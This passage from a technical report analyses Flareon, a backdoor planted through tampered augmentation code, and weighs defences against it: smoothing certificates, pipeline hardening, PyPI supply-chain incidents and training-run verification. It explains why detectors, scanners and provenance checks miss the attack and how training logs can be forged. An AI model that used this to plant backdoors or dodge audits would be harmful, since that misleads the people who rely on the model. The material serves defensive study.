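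Neither of these two recent evaluations includes an attack through augmentation code. Wang, Tian and colleagues altered stored data. Abad and colleagues mention malicious code as one way to plant a backdoor, but their own experiments, more than 3,000 in total, used five other attacks: BadNets, Blended, WaNet, AdvDoor and Narcissus. Their review also found that defences are usually tested narrowly. Most have been tested only against attacks with false labels, and hardly any against an attacker who knows the defence. Over 73% of the evaluations use MNIST or CIFAR-10, and about 20% use ImageNet. When Abad and colleagues repeated tests under harder conditions, many defences performed much worse than in their published results.

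The main direct evidence about Flareon therefore comes from its inventors. They had no reason to hide a defence's success, and they did report the higher scores for learned fields, but a defence often needs adjusting before it works properly. For example, Wang, Tian and colleagues found that the official code for anti-backdoor learning badly reduced the accuracy of clean models until they lowered one of its learning rates.

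### Drowning the trigger in noise

The survey *Backdoor Learning* (2020) points out that attackers have bypassed almost all defences that rely on observed behaviour when they knew which defence they faced. This led researchers to look for defences with a mathematical guarantee, most of which build on randomised smoothing.

In its basic form, randomised smoothing adds random noise to a test image many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the class with the most votes. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the winning class gets at least a share $p_A$ of the votes, and the next class at most $p_B$. The vote then comes out the same for every altered image within the distance

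$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a share into the corresponding number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. With $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the radius $R$ is $2.33\,\sigma$.

This guarantee concerns the finished model, so it holds regardless of the training process. If the radius around a cat picture is larger than the distance to its distorted copy, the trigger can't change the vote. On CIFAR-10, the default fixed fields have an average distance of 1.65, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1. For the radius to cover this distance with $p_A = 0.99$, the noise needs a standard deviation of 0.71, which would obscure most of the picture. The weakest learned fields have a distance of 0.39, which needs a standard deviation of only 0.17.

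But the model also has to give 99% of the noisy copies the same class, and a backdoored model may not. Qin and colleagues tried smoothing on a model whose training code had distorted 90% of the images. With smoothing, clean accuracy was 63.72% and the attack still succeeded 99.16% of the time. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only changes within the radius.

### Guarantees about the training data

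The idea can be extended by treating all of training as one function whose input is the training set and the test image. In *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020) added noise to all of this input, trained a separate classifier on each noisy copy and let the classifiers vote. The guarantee holds up to a certain number of changed values, whether pixels or labels. They trained 10,000 small networks, each on 100 images of handwritten ones and sevens. For 36% of the test images, the vote was correct and guaranteed to stay correct if an attacker changed up to two values. Flareon can change about 41 million pixels in one epoch of CIFAR-10, since it distorts 40,000 images of 1,024 pixels each.

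Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, measure the size of the changes instead of their number. If $\delta_i$ is the pattern that the attacker adds to training image $i$, the guarantee applies when

$$\sqrt{\sum_i \lVert \delta_i \rVert_2^2} < R .$$

The vote on a triggered image is then the same as if the patterns had never been in the training set. It may still be wrong, but the attacker has gained nothing from planting the patterns. (The formal definition removes only the patterns and keeps any false labels, which makes no difference for Flareon.)

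Because the sum runs over all training images, even slight distortions quickly add up. With Gaussian noise the formula for $R$ is the same as before, so with $\sigma = 1$ and 99% agreement the limit is 2.33. Two images with a distortion of 1.65 already reach it, because $\sqrt{2} \times 1.65 = 2.33$. The 40,000 images of one epoch give

$$\sqrt{40{,}000} \times 1.65 = 330 .$$

The noise would need a standard deviation of about 142 to cover that, while the colour values range only from 0 to 1. With the weakest learned fields, the sum is still 78.

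When Qin and colleagues tested RAB, its robust accuracy was 9.71% with half of the images distorted and 3.82% with the usual 80%. Their definition of robust accuracy is hard to reconcile with their table, in which undefended models score 0, but the figures make sense as the percentage of triggered images on which RAB stopped the attack.

A deeper problem than the size of the distortion is that the theorem compares two training sets that go through the same training function. An attacker who tampers with the augmentation code changes the function and leaves the training set alone, so every $\delta_i$ is zero. The condition is met and the guarantee holds, but it is worthless because both models it compares were trained by the tampered code on the same clean data. All the classifiers in the vote have the backdoor, and on a triggered image they may agree on the attacker's class by a wide margin.

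Deep Partition Aggregation, a defense based on voting, limits the damage from poisoned images but not from tampered augmentation code. It splits the training set into separate parts and trains one model on each. Suppose 50 models classify an image, 34 as a cat and 16 as a dog. Each poisoned image can corrupt only the model trained on it, so eight poisoned images can at worst change the vote to 26 to 24, which still gives "cat". Tampered augmentation code runs in every training, so it can corrupt all 50 models.

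*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) makes guarantees of this kind more flexible. It combines noise at test time with one of two training methods, Deep Partition Aggregation or differentially private training, and computes a single guarantee against an attacker who changes both the training data and the test image. The experiments use MNIST and CIFAR-10. The tighter calculation helps against poisoned data, but it still assumes that the training code has not been tampered with.

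Weber and colleagues note two further limits of their method: it covers only changes of bounded size, and it takes a lot of computation for deep networks because each vote requires training many models. They suggest extending it to other kinds of transformation. A guarantee based on how far pixels move would suit Flareon better than one based on how much their brightness changes, because Flareon moves each pixel by at most about half a pixel in either direction. Such a guarantee would still have to assume that the code has not been tampered with.

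### Measuring how easily a pipeline learns a backdoor

In *Mithridates* (2023), Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov measure how much of the training data an attacker would have to poison before the model learns any backdoor. They then choose training settings that raise this amount, rather than looking for a particular backdoor.

In Mithridates, engineers measure resistance to backdoors by poisoning their own training data with an artificial trigger that is very easy to learn. They train with larger and larger shares of poisoned images and note the point at which the attack success rate starts to rise steeply. A realistic trigger is fainter and should need at least as many images, so this point serves as a cautious estimate for unknown attacks. Companies already search for hyperparameters that give high accuracy. Mithridates adds resistance as a second goal of that search, and the engineers choose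 a compromise between the two. In the experiments, the chosen settings raised resistance to several kinds of backdoor by a factor of 3 to 5 and lowered accuracy only slightly.

The method is attractive because it doesn't require new training code. Against Flareon, though, a fivefold increase in the number of poisoned images needed is probably too small. If a pipeline used to learn a backdoor from 100 poisoned images out of 50,000 and now needs 500, an attacker who can add only a few images to a public dataset would struggle to add enough. Flareon's code distorts 40,000 images per epoch with no extra effort from the attacker. Settings that stop a model from memorising rare examples also have little effect on a trigger that appears in most of the training images.

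The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because Flareon's faint trigger and correct labels mean it needs far more images than an attack with an easy trigger and false labels. On tiny-ImageNet, Flareon's success changed sharply with the share of distorted images, so even a modest change in the hyperparameters could matter there. The attacker could compensate by making the distortion stronger.

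Mithridates also can't reveal that a pipeline is already compromised. The engineers test for a trigger they planted themselves. If Flareon were already in the pipeline, its fields would be applied in every test run but wouldn't affect that measurement much.

### Backdoors that no inspection can find

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some backdoors are undetectable in two situations, which differ in what the inspector can see.

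In the first case, the inspector can send inputs to the model and read its answers, as a customer of an online service can. The attacker can take any classifier and add a check for a digital signature. A signature is a string of bits that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but anyone with the public key can verify it. One part of the input serves as the message and another as the signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise, it behaves like the original classifier.

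A common type of signature is 512 bits long, so it fits into the last bits of 512 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image and changes each by at most one step out of 255. To find an input on which the two models disagree, the inspector would have to forge a signature. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which much of the internet also relies on. It also assumes that the inspector has realistic computing power, since someone with unlimited time could try every possible signature.

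This backdoor isn't hidden from a person who can read the model itself, because the signature check is an unusual component. The second result covers an inspector who can read the model and also see the training data. It concerns the random-features backdoor that Collins and colleagues later built, and it is much narrower because it applies only to models with fixed random features. For cosine features, it depends on the assumption that continuous learning with errors, a problem about hidden directions in noisy data, is hard to solve. For a related kind of model with a single layer of random neurons, it depends on the assumption that a faint, sparse pattern in random data is hard to find.

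A model of this kind without a backdoor might be robust, meaning that small changes to an input rarely alter its output. In the backdoored version, someone who knows the secret can alter the output for any input with a small change. Because no efficient test can tell the two models apart, no efficient test can certify from the model alone that it is robust.

The theorems rule out a detector that works on every model an attacker could build, but neither proof covers Flareon, where an ordinary deep network learns the displacement fields by gradient descent. Neural Cleanse and STRIP fail to detect Flareon because they look for the wrong thing, so a search designed for those fields might still work.

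A defender can sometimes disable a trigger without finding it. For example, if the trigger is a signature in the last bits of an image, the service can change each colour value at random by a step or two before classifying the image. This invalidates the signature, so the backdoor doesn't activate, and the picture looks the same. Flareon's fields are harder to disable this way, because removing them takes enough noise or blurring to reduce accuracy on ordinary images as well.

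## Controlling the code that enters a training pipeline

Checks on a finished model can easily miss a backdoor like Flareon's, so it helps to keep altered code out of the training pipeline. Most of the code in a pipeline comes from strangers, and Python users usually install it from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public site where anyone can register an unused name and upload a package. Most packages also install others that they depend on. Between 2022 and 2026, attackers put malicious code into several packages that machine learning developers use. According to the published accounts, the attackers wanted passwords, access keys or computing time. None of these accounts describes a backdoor in a model.

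### Routes into a package

The most direct route is to steal the credentials of someone who can publish the package. The attacker then uploads a new version under the real name, and users receive it as an ordinary update.

An attacker without credentials can register a name that resembles a popular package's, such as a common misspelling, and wait for users to mistype it. Dependency confusion works even when users type the name correctly. Many organisations keep some packages on their own separate index. If an attacker uploads a package with the same name to PyPI, the installer finds both and may choose the attacker's.

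An attacker can also submit a change to an open-source project and hope that a maintainer accepts it. In a case discovered in 2024, a contributor to the compression library XZ Utils spent more than two years earning trust before adding a backdoor. This route suits Flareon well because new augmentation functions are normal contributions and the malicious part is only a few lines long. If a maintainer approved the change, users would receive it in an official release.

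### Four thefts

The torchtriton incident of December 2022 was a case of dependency confusion. PyTorch kept a package called torchtriton on its own index for its nightly version, a test version that changes daily. Someone registered the same name on PyPI, and the installer gave priority to PyPI's copy, which uploaded sensitive data from the user's computer. Infosecurity Magazine reported that a warning about the incident covered Linux installations between 25 and 30 December, and that the malicious package was downloaded more than 2,300 times in a week.

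LiteLLM, a library for sending requests to many language model providers through one interface, was attacked twice in 2026. The March attack began in Trivy, a security scanner. Trivy's developer had replaced the project's credentials after an earlier theft, but not all at once. According to Trend Micro, a criminal group called TeamPCP used credentials that still worked to add malicious code to Trivy's build tools on 19 March. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, LiteLLM's automated build ran Trivy without pinning its version, and the malicious code stole the token LiteLLM used to publish to PyPI. On 24 March the group uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) identifies as 1.82.7 and 1.82.8.

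The October attack began with a mistake at LiteLLM itself. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, the company's own investigation, give this sequence:

1. On 27 May, a configuration file in a public repository exposed the master key to an internal tool. LiteLLM removed the file but didn't revoke the key.
2. On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter the tool and copied a GitHub token that belonged to an owner of the organisation. This gave access to all its repositories.
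3. The attacker added automated jobs to internal repositories, and these collected the tokens of two engineers.
4. With the owner's token, the attacker switched off the restrictions on the release repository and pointed the release process at a malicious copy of the source.
5. On 21 October, the attacker started a release with one token and approved it with another.

Version 1.107.0 was on PyPI for 104 minutes. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the security company Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying out stolen Amazon cloud credentials.

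On 17 November 2026, two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI agents, appeared on PyPI. PyPI blocked the first, but the attacker could still publish and uploaded the second, according to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026). Infobae's *Una herramienta de Microsoft escondía malware capaz de robar claves de GitHub* (2026) reports that researchers suspect someone had gained access to an account with permission to publish.

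### Why the same access would serve a backdoor

Both the October and the November attacks used startup files. Python runs the instructions in certain files in its package folder every time it starts. In the second Microsoft version, a 23-byte file with a single line loaded the malicious module, according to IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten*. The code therefore ran whenever anyone started Python, even if they never used the package. Less than a month earlier, Microsoft researchers had analysed the technique in the LiteLLM release (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026, *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*).

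Gao and colleagues showed that any package in a Python program can overwrite functions in the others. A startup file could therefore replace an augmentation function before training begins, even if the file comes from a package unrelated to images. LiteLLM and Agent Framework are tools for working with language models, so many of their users probably don't train image classifiers in the same environment. Ultralytics, a widely used computer vision library, is a closer match. In December 2024, attackers used its official package to spread cryptocurrency-mining software, according to HeadTopics' *LiteLLM 해킹 사고, AI 연동 도구 공급망 보건의 위험성 증대*.

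The lack of a known case involving a model backdoor is weak evidence that none exists. Stolen data has to leave the computer and cryptocurrency mining uses a lot of processing power, so both attract attention. A backdoor doesn't need to send data out or use much processing power, and the model's owner may never see the trigger.

### What each control would have stopped

The table compares the four thefts with a hypothetical attack in which a maintainer accepts Flareon's code as a contribution. Its entries are inferred from the published accounts, not from tests.

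| Control | torchtriton | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October | Agent Framework | Flareon as a contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed versions with hashes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only until the next update |
| Waiting a week before updating | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if someone finds it first |
| Trusted publishing | No | Possibly | No | Unknown | No |
| Checking signatures | Yes | Probably | No | Unknown | No |
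| Checking provenance | Yes | Probably | Yes | Unknown | No |
| Approval by two people | No | No | No | Unknown | Only if a reviewer sees the problem |
| Blocking outgoing connections | Probably | Probably | Probably | Probably | No |

### Fixed versions and delayed updates

A project can pin its packages by listing the exact version of each one instead of accepting the newest. It can also list a hash for each file, a 256-bit number that a function such as SHA-256 computes from the file's contents. If even one byte changes, the hash no longer matches and the installer rejects the file. After the March attack, LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) added SHA-256 hashes for the releases the company had audited.

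Pinning code by version label is weaker than pinning it by hash, because someone with access to the project can make the label refer to different code. TeamPCP pointed 76 of the 77 version labels of one of Trivy's build tools to malicious code. Projects that pinned one of those labels received the malicious code unless they had also pinned the hash of the original.

Lock files, which record pinned versions, would have protected a project from the malicious Microsoft releases unless someone updated the lock file while one of those releases was online. IT-Administrator writes that lock files would not have helped because the releases came from the real publisher, but that is true only if such an update took place. A project locked to version 1.26.0 would have kept installing 1.26.0.

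Download figures from October suggest that pinning protected many users. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) cites about 23 million downloads of LiteLLM a week. At that rate, 104 minutes would bring

$$\frac{23{,}000{,}000}{7 \times 24 \times 60} \times 104 \approx 237{,}000$$

downloads of all versions together. Wiz's 49,000 is about a fifth of that. The estimate ignores differences between times of day, but most installations during the attack were probably requesting an older version.

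Waiting before installing an update gives other people time to find problems with it. PyPI carried the Microsoft versions for less than an hour, according to ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen*, and the fake torchtriton package for about five days. A rule against installing anything less than a week old would have avoided all four thefts. The rule needs exceptions for urgent security fixes, which it would otherwise delay.

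The benefit of waiting before installing a package depends on how quickly someone finds the malicious code. If discovery is equally likely at any moment and takes a time $m$ on average, the probability that the code is still undetected after a delay $D$ is $e^{-D/m}$. For $m = 2$ hours and a delay of a week, this is practically zero. If an attack like Flareon goes unnoticed for a year on average, the probability is $e^{-7/365} \approx 0.98$, so a week's delay hardly helps.

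Pinning has the same limit, because a matching hash shows only that a file has not changed since the hash was recorded. If the file already contained the distortion then, every later installation will too.

### A protected release process that published malware

LiteLLM had improved its release process considerably after March. The October attack is therefore a useful test of such measures.

One of them was trusted publishing, in which PyPI accepts a release from a particular automated workflow in a particular repository and gives that workflow a short-lived credential. In March, LiteLLM still relied on a long-lived token (Giskard, 2026), and anyone who copied it could publish from anywhere. Trusted publishing removes that token, but it might not have been enough alone. Malicious code inside the publishing workflow can request a fresh credential, just as the code in the Microsoft package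 requested new tokens from cloud services. LiteLLM therefore also moved its checks and its releases into separate repositories, so that a compromised scanner could no longer easily reach the publishing credentials.

By October the company also signed its container images, which are ready-to-run packages of its software. Only an account tied to one laptop in the office could approve a release, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. Even so, LiteLLM acknowledges that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version.

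The approval rules caused the attacker some trouble. The first attempt to change the release repository failed because the attacker couldn't get the required approvals. The attacker then used the owner's token to disable the rule, a more conspicuous step that an automatic alert could have reported. The laptop requirement might have been another obstacle, but LiteLLM had relaxed it that week so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. Jensen and Wang note that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove that requirement anyway.

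Requiring two people to approve a change adds little protection if one break-in can expose both of their accounts. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of stealing any one engineer's token. The chance of stealing two particular engineers' tokens is 0.01% if the thefts are independent, but close to 1% if one break-in exposes both. At LiteLLM, access to the build system exposed both engineers' tokens, and tokens of this kind don't require a second login step.

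The signature did not stop the attack either. It proves that someone with access to the signing key signed the file, and the hijacked pipeline had that access. In November, LiteLLM switched to keyless signing with cosign, a tool from the Sigstore project. The workflow now proves its identity for each release and receives a certificate that is valid for a few minutes, and a public log records the signature. This leaves no stored key to steal, but a hijacked workflow would still receive a certificate because its identity is genuine.

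### Checking where a release came from

A provenance attestation is a signed statement of which source and build process produced a piece of software. The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) framework grades how hard these statements are to forge. At its higher levels, the build service writes and signs the statement, and the project's own build scripts can't access the signing key.

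This control could have exposed the October release. Help Net Security reports that the container image's build records listed the source repository as "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of "BerriAI/litellm". A person could easily overlook the hyphen, but a program that compares the two names would reject the release. This check works only if users have decided in advance which repository to accept.

A provenance check would probably have helped in the March compromise of LiteLLM too. According to ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, the malicious code was not in LiteLLM's public source on GitHub. The attackers published it with a stolen token. An installer that required an attestation from LiteLLM's usual build process would have rejected the package, unless the attackers had also managed to run that process.

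The October attacker had owner-level access and could have added the malicious code to the real repository. The attestation would then have named the correct source, but other developers might have noticed the code in public view. That is a serious drawback for someone distributing a password stealer, but it matters much less for Flareon, because its code can pass for ordinary augmentation. If the maintainers accepted Flareon's code, a perfect attestation would prove that the release contains exactly what they accepted, including the distortion.

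### What malware scanners look for

Several security companies spotted the October release within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso*. If the 49,000 downloads were spread evenly over the 104 minutes, about 46,000 came after the first six, so fast detection helps users only if the installer or the index acts on it.

Scanners can find this kind of malware quickly because theft requires actions that they can look for by name and that an ordinary library rarely needs in combination. The Microsoft package started a background process, searched for variables with names such as "TOKEN" and "SECRET", read the settings of up to 300 other programs, and sent everything to an outside address. The LiteLLM code from October encrypted what it found, sent it to a domain that resembled the company's own, and checked every hour for more code to run.

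Malware often hides its main part as encoded text, but the encoding itself is a clue. If character $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of a text, the entropy per character is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i .$$

Encrypted data encoded in Base64, a common encoding, uses its 64 characters about equally often, so its entropy is close to $\log_2 64 = 6$ bits per character. Ordinary program text has lower entropy because spaces and a few letters are much more common than other characters. A long passage close to 6 bits is a reason to look more closely.

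Flareon's code with fixed fields opens no files or connections and starts no processes. It can generate the fields from a random seed, so it doesn't have to include a suspicious block of stored data. A search for dangerous operations would find only those that legitimate augmentation code also uses.

### Tracing labels through the code

A better way to detect this attack would be taint analysis, which marks a value at its source and follows everything computed from it. The tool would mark the labels and raise an alarm if they influence the returned images. In Flareon, the mark would pass from the label to the field, the sampling positions and then the pixels. In benign mixup, it would reach only the new labels. Swapping the labels checks for the same influence in a running program, but taint analysis examines the program text, so it could also cover code that hasn't run yet.

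Python makes this difficult because a program can choose functions by name or replace them while it runs. The tool then either loses track of the label or has to treat every part of the program as a place the label could reach, which causes false alarms. Like the label-swapping test, the analysis would flag adversarial training, which is harmless, and miss malicious code that recognises the class from the picture.

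False alarms matter because malicious code is rare. Suppose that one in 10,000 augmentation functions contains an attack and that a tool flags 90% of the malicious functions and 2% of the honest ones. Among 10,000 functions it raises about 200 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 correct ones. The share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.02 \times 9{,}999} \approx 0.45\%,$$

or about one in 220. Reviewers who investigate hundreds of harmless functions may stop taking the alarms seriously. Checking only functions that have changed since the last release would reduce the number of alarms, though not the share that are false.

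Nobody appears to have published detection and false-alarm rates for tampered augmentation code. The nearest evidence comes from Li and colleagues (2026), who found that four scanners and 30 language-model reviews all missed their secret-stealing code. If each review had an independent chance $d$ of identifying the attack, the probability of 30 failures would be $(1-d)^{30}$. This falls below 5% when $d$ is above 9.5%, so the true rate was probably under about one in ten. The reviews were probably not fully independent, so this limit is less certain. Newer models might detect more, as might more specific instructions, such as a request to list every way a label can affect an image.

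### What a human reviewer has to read

A reviewer who reads the source on GitHub may not be reading the code that users install. In October, the public source for version 1.107.0 was clean, and the malicious files were only in the published packages and container images. Someone can catch this by rebuilding the package from the public source and comparing the result with the published files. That comparison would have revealed the additional startup files. It is easiest when the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces the same bytes. Otherwise, harmless differences such as build timestamps also show up.

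Comparing the source with the package doesn't help with an accepted contribution, because the two match, so the reviewer has to understand what the function does to the images. A useful rule for augmentation libraries is that contributors must explain in writing why a function needs labels. The reviewer should also ask why a distortion stays the same from one batch to the next, since augmentation normally draws new random values each time. Flareon with fixed fields would raise both questions. A contributor might plausibly answer that the function adapts the distortion to each class, so the reviewer would need experimental evidence that this improves accuracy.

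### Sandboxes and least privilege

Some controls limit the damage after malicious code has arrived. A sandbox runs a program with restricted access to files, the network and other programs. Under the principle of least privilege, each component gets only the access its task requires. Both LiteLLM attacks exploited violations of this principle. In March, the build system gave Trivy all its secrets, including a publishing token that a security scanner does not need. In October, the internal tool held an owner's token, although it was only meant to propose code changes.

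After the Microsoft incident, Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder recommended installing packages from an internal collection of approved versions, deleting build environments after each job and making credentials expire within an hour. Help Net Security reports that he also advised blocking outgoing connections to addresses not on an approved list. With these measures in place, a password stealer would find little to take and would be unable to send it out.

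Sandboxes and network blocks don't stop Flareon. Its code takes images and labels as input and outputs only altered images, which a sandbox has to let through because augmentation code exists to produce them. Limiting how much each pixel may change wouldn't help much either, because Flareon changes images less than many ordinary augmentations do. Restricting what the code can access helps only if the restriction also covers the labels. Even theft can get around a network block. In the attack by Li and colleagues, the secrets leave the company inside the fine-tuned model.

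Isolation still helps. If the augmentation code runs in a separate process and environment with only the few packages it needs, a startup file in an unrelated package can't replace the augmentation function. An attacker has to compromise one of those few packages rather than any of several hundred. Blocking outgoing connections also makes Flareon's learned variant less useful, because the malicious code can't send the final fields to the attacker.

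## Proving what a training run did

A company that buys a trained model may want to know whether the declared code, data and random seeds produced it, and whether that code is harmless. Methods for verifying training runs address only the first question. Most are designed to catch a dishonest trainer, such as a cloud provider that skips steps to save money or plants a backdoor. But when the backdoor comes from a tampered augmentation library, the trainer is usually honest and doesn't know about it.

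In a secret swap, someone replaces the augmentation code during a training run, but the run's records still name the genuine code. In the declared-library case, the records correctly name a malicious library, and the trainer uses it as recorded.

### Rerunning parts of the training

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that trainers keep a log which others can check by repeating some of the work. The log contains checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at regular intervals), the list of images in every batch, hashes of those images, and the hyperparameters. To check the segment between two checkpoints, a verifier loads the weights $W_t$, repeats the $m$ training steps that follow and compares the result $W'_{t+m}$ with the logged weights. The segment passes if

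$$\lVert W'_{t+m} - W_{t+m} \rVert < \delta .$$

The tolerance $\delta$ is necessary because graphics cards add numbers in varying order and round differently each time. It has to be larger than the error of an honest rerun and smaller than the distance between two independently trained models. Jia and colleagues measured both for a small network on CIFAR-10. Rerunning one step at a time gave an error of 0.1% of the distance between independent models. Rerunning all 200 epochs at once gave 95.5%, even with the same initial weights and batches. A verifier therefore has to check short segments of training.

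To save work, the verifier can check a random sample. If $a$ of $n$ segments are false and the verifier reruns $k$, the chance of including at least one false segment is

$$1 - \binom{n-a}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k} .$$

If one of $n$ segments is false, rerunning $k$ segments chosen at random has a $k/n$ chance of finding it. With 200 segments, rerunning 10 gives a 5% chance, and a 95% chance would take 190 reruns. If 20 of the 200 are false, rerunning 10 has a 66% chance of finding at least one.

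Secretly swapping in Flareon for the whole run affects every segment, so rerunning any one of them is enough to detect the swap if the difference exceeds the tolerance. The AugMix attack by Rance and colleagues used only ten malicious batches, which fit into one segment. Those batches came at the end of the run, so a verifier would be wise to always rerun the last segment.

Judging by the model with two weights, $w_c$ for the picture's content and $w_f$ for the displacement field, a swap is easiest to see early in training. With honest code, the gradient for $w_f$ is always zero. With Flareon's code and both weights at zero, each distorted image adds 0.5 to the gradient's size, so the batch average is $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$. Once $w_c$ reaches 5, the average is only $0.8 \times 0.0067 = 0.005$. A late swap might therefore stay within the tolerance, but the model would also learn less from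 the distorted images in each step.

### Forged logs

The tolerance also helps forgers. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes how someone with a stolen model could invent its training history. The forger picks initial weights and places false checkpoints on a straight line between them and the stolen weights, with each gap smaller than $\delta$. They then alter the training images slightly until training on them hardly moves the weights. A rerun from one checkpoint therefore stays close to it and ends within $\delta$ of the next.

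Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that Zhang and colleagues' forgery worked only with generous settings. On CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues had assumed 100 steps between checkpoints and a tolerance of 10%. When Fang and colleagues cut both by a factor of ten, the forgery failed. But they also built their own forgeries, which work across different settings and need much less computation.

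Some attacks exploit how the verifier chooses which segments of the training run to check. Jia and colleagues proposed checking the largest weight changes in each epoch, because they expected forgeries to contain unusually large jumps. An attacker who knows this rule can control which segments are checked. Choosing segments at random after the trainer has submitted the log prevents this. Fang and colleagues conclude that a provably secure version of the scheme would require a better theory of how deep networks learn.

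Forgers of this kind want to save the resources needed for training. Someone who hides a backdoor has already trained the model and may be willing to use more resources to make a convincing log, so a defence that only makes forgery more resource-intensive isn't enough.

### Checking which data the model saw

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set a stricter goal, which is to resist any forger with a realistic amount of computing power. They use the fact that a model temporarily memorises what it has just seen. For a training example $d$ and weights $W$, they define memorisation as

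$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on held-out data} - \text{loss on } d .$$

Suppose the average loss on held-out text is 3.2, and the loss on a certain passage is 3.2 before the segment that contains it and 3.0 afterwards. Memorisation, the average loss minus the passage's loss, has risen from 0 to 0.2, which suggests that the model trained on the passage in that segment. If the log is accurate, memorisation of a segment's data is on average highest at the checkpoint right after that segment. Invented checkpoints between two real ones don't have this pattern.

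The test needs no retraining, and checking 1% of the data for GPT-2 with 124 million weights added about 1.3% to the computation. But the test can't reveal undeclared data, because the verifier doesn't know which examples to try. To look for undeclared data, Choi and colleagues rerun suspicious segments of training. They acknowledge that the method doesn't catch small additions and can't yet detect inserted backdoors.

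If someone secretly replaced the augmentation code with Flareon, the training run would probably still pass the memorisation test. The model would still train on the declared images, only slightly distorted, so it should memorise them much as usual. Only a rerun with the genuine augmentation code would reveal the swap.

### Making different graphics cards agree

Verification would be simpler if an honest rerun gave exactly the same weights. The main obstacle is rounding, which makes a sum depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, $(100 + 0.4) + 0.4$ gives 100, because each sum rounds back to 100, but $100 + (0.4 + 0.4)$ gives 101. Different models of graphics card add numbers in different orders, and training magnifies the resulting differences.

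In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) train with 64-bit numbers and round each layer's results to 32 bits. This removes most differences between the trainer's and auditor's results, but a difference remains when the two results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. For example, if one GPU computes 2.4999 and another 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded values near a boundary, and the auditor rounds them the same way. In the tests, the auditor had to correct only 20 to 25 values per step.

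"Optimistic" means that the client accepts the model unless somebody challenges it. An auditor who challenges it repeats the whole training. Trainer and auditor each put the hashes of their checkpoints in a Merkle tree, in which every entry above the bottom row is a hash of the entries directly below it. If the two top hashes match, so do all the checkpoints. Otherwise, a binary search finds the point where the runs diverged. This takes at most 17 comparisons when there is a hash for each of 78,200 steps, and a judge then needs to repeat only the disputed step.

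The results matched exactly on three types of Nvidia card, for a ResNet-50 with 23 million weights and a GPT-2 with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. Storage is a bigger problem, because the compressed ResNet-50 log took at least 91 megabytes per step, or about 7 terabytes for its 100 epochs.

Requiring an exact match means the trainer can't hide a secret swap within an allowed margin of error. The trainer could still record false rounding directions, but Srivastava and colleagues argue that this only lets the trainer choose among correctly trained models, not plant an arbitrary backdoor.

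### Checking larger models

Research in 2026 has concentrated on reducing the computation these checks need. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) accepts small numerical differences but compares gradients instead of weights, because clipping and scaling can hide the effects of tampering on the weights. It sets the tolerance by running untampered training on different graphics cards. Excluding this setup, the system added 14.3% to the computation. It detected every case of four common deviations, including tampering with data on its way to the model. It covers only deviations that show up in the gradients and excludes attacks on the optimiser's stored state.

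Su and colleagues report that the check wrongly rejected less than 0.5% of honest training when the settings stayed fixed. If that rate applied independently to each segment, an audit of ten segments would reject up to $1 - 0.995^{10} \approx 4.9\%$ of honest runs.

Saving full checkpoints is impractical for large models, since 2 billion weights take up about 8 gigabytes at 32 bits each. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a scheme that keeps only the segments it later selects for checking, so it never has to store more than one epoch. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) instead record a small sketch of the weights after every update, computed by multiplying the weights by fixed random directions. With two weights, 3 and 1, and the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$, the sketch is $0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2.6$. Changing just one weight changes the sketch, so a cheater who wants to keep it at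 2.6 has to change both, for example by $+0.4$ and $-0.3$. In a large model, a hidden change must therefore affect many weights, which makes it easier to find when the verifier repeats a random sample of updates.

For a language model with 2.02 billion weights, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The fast version assumes that the trainer can't forge or modify the obfuscated program that signs the records.

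### Cryptographic proofs

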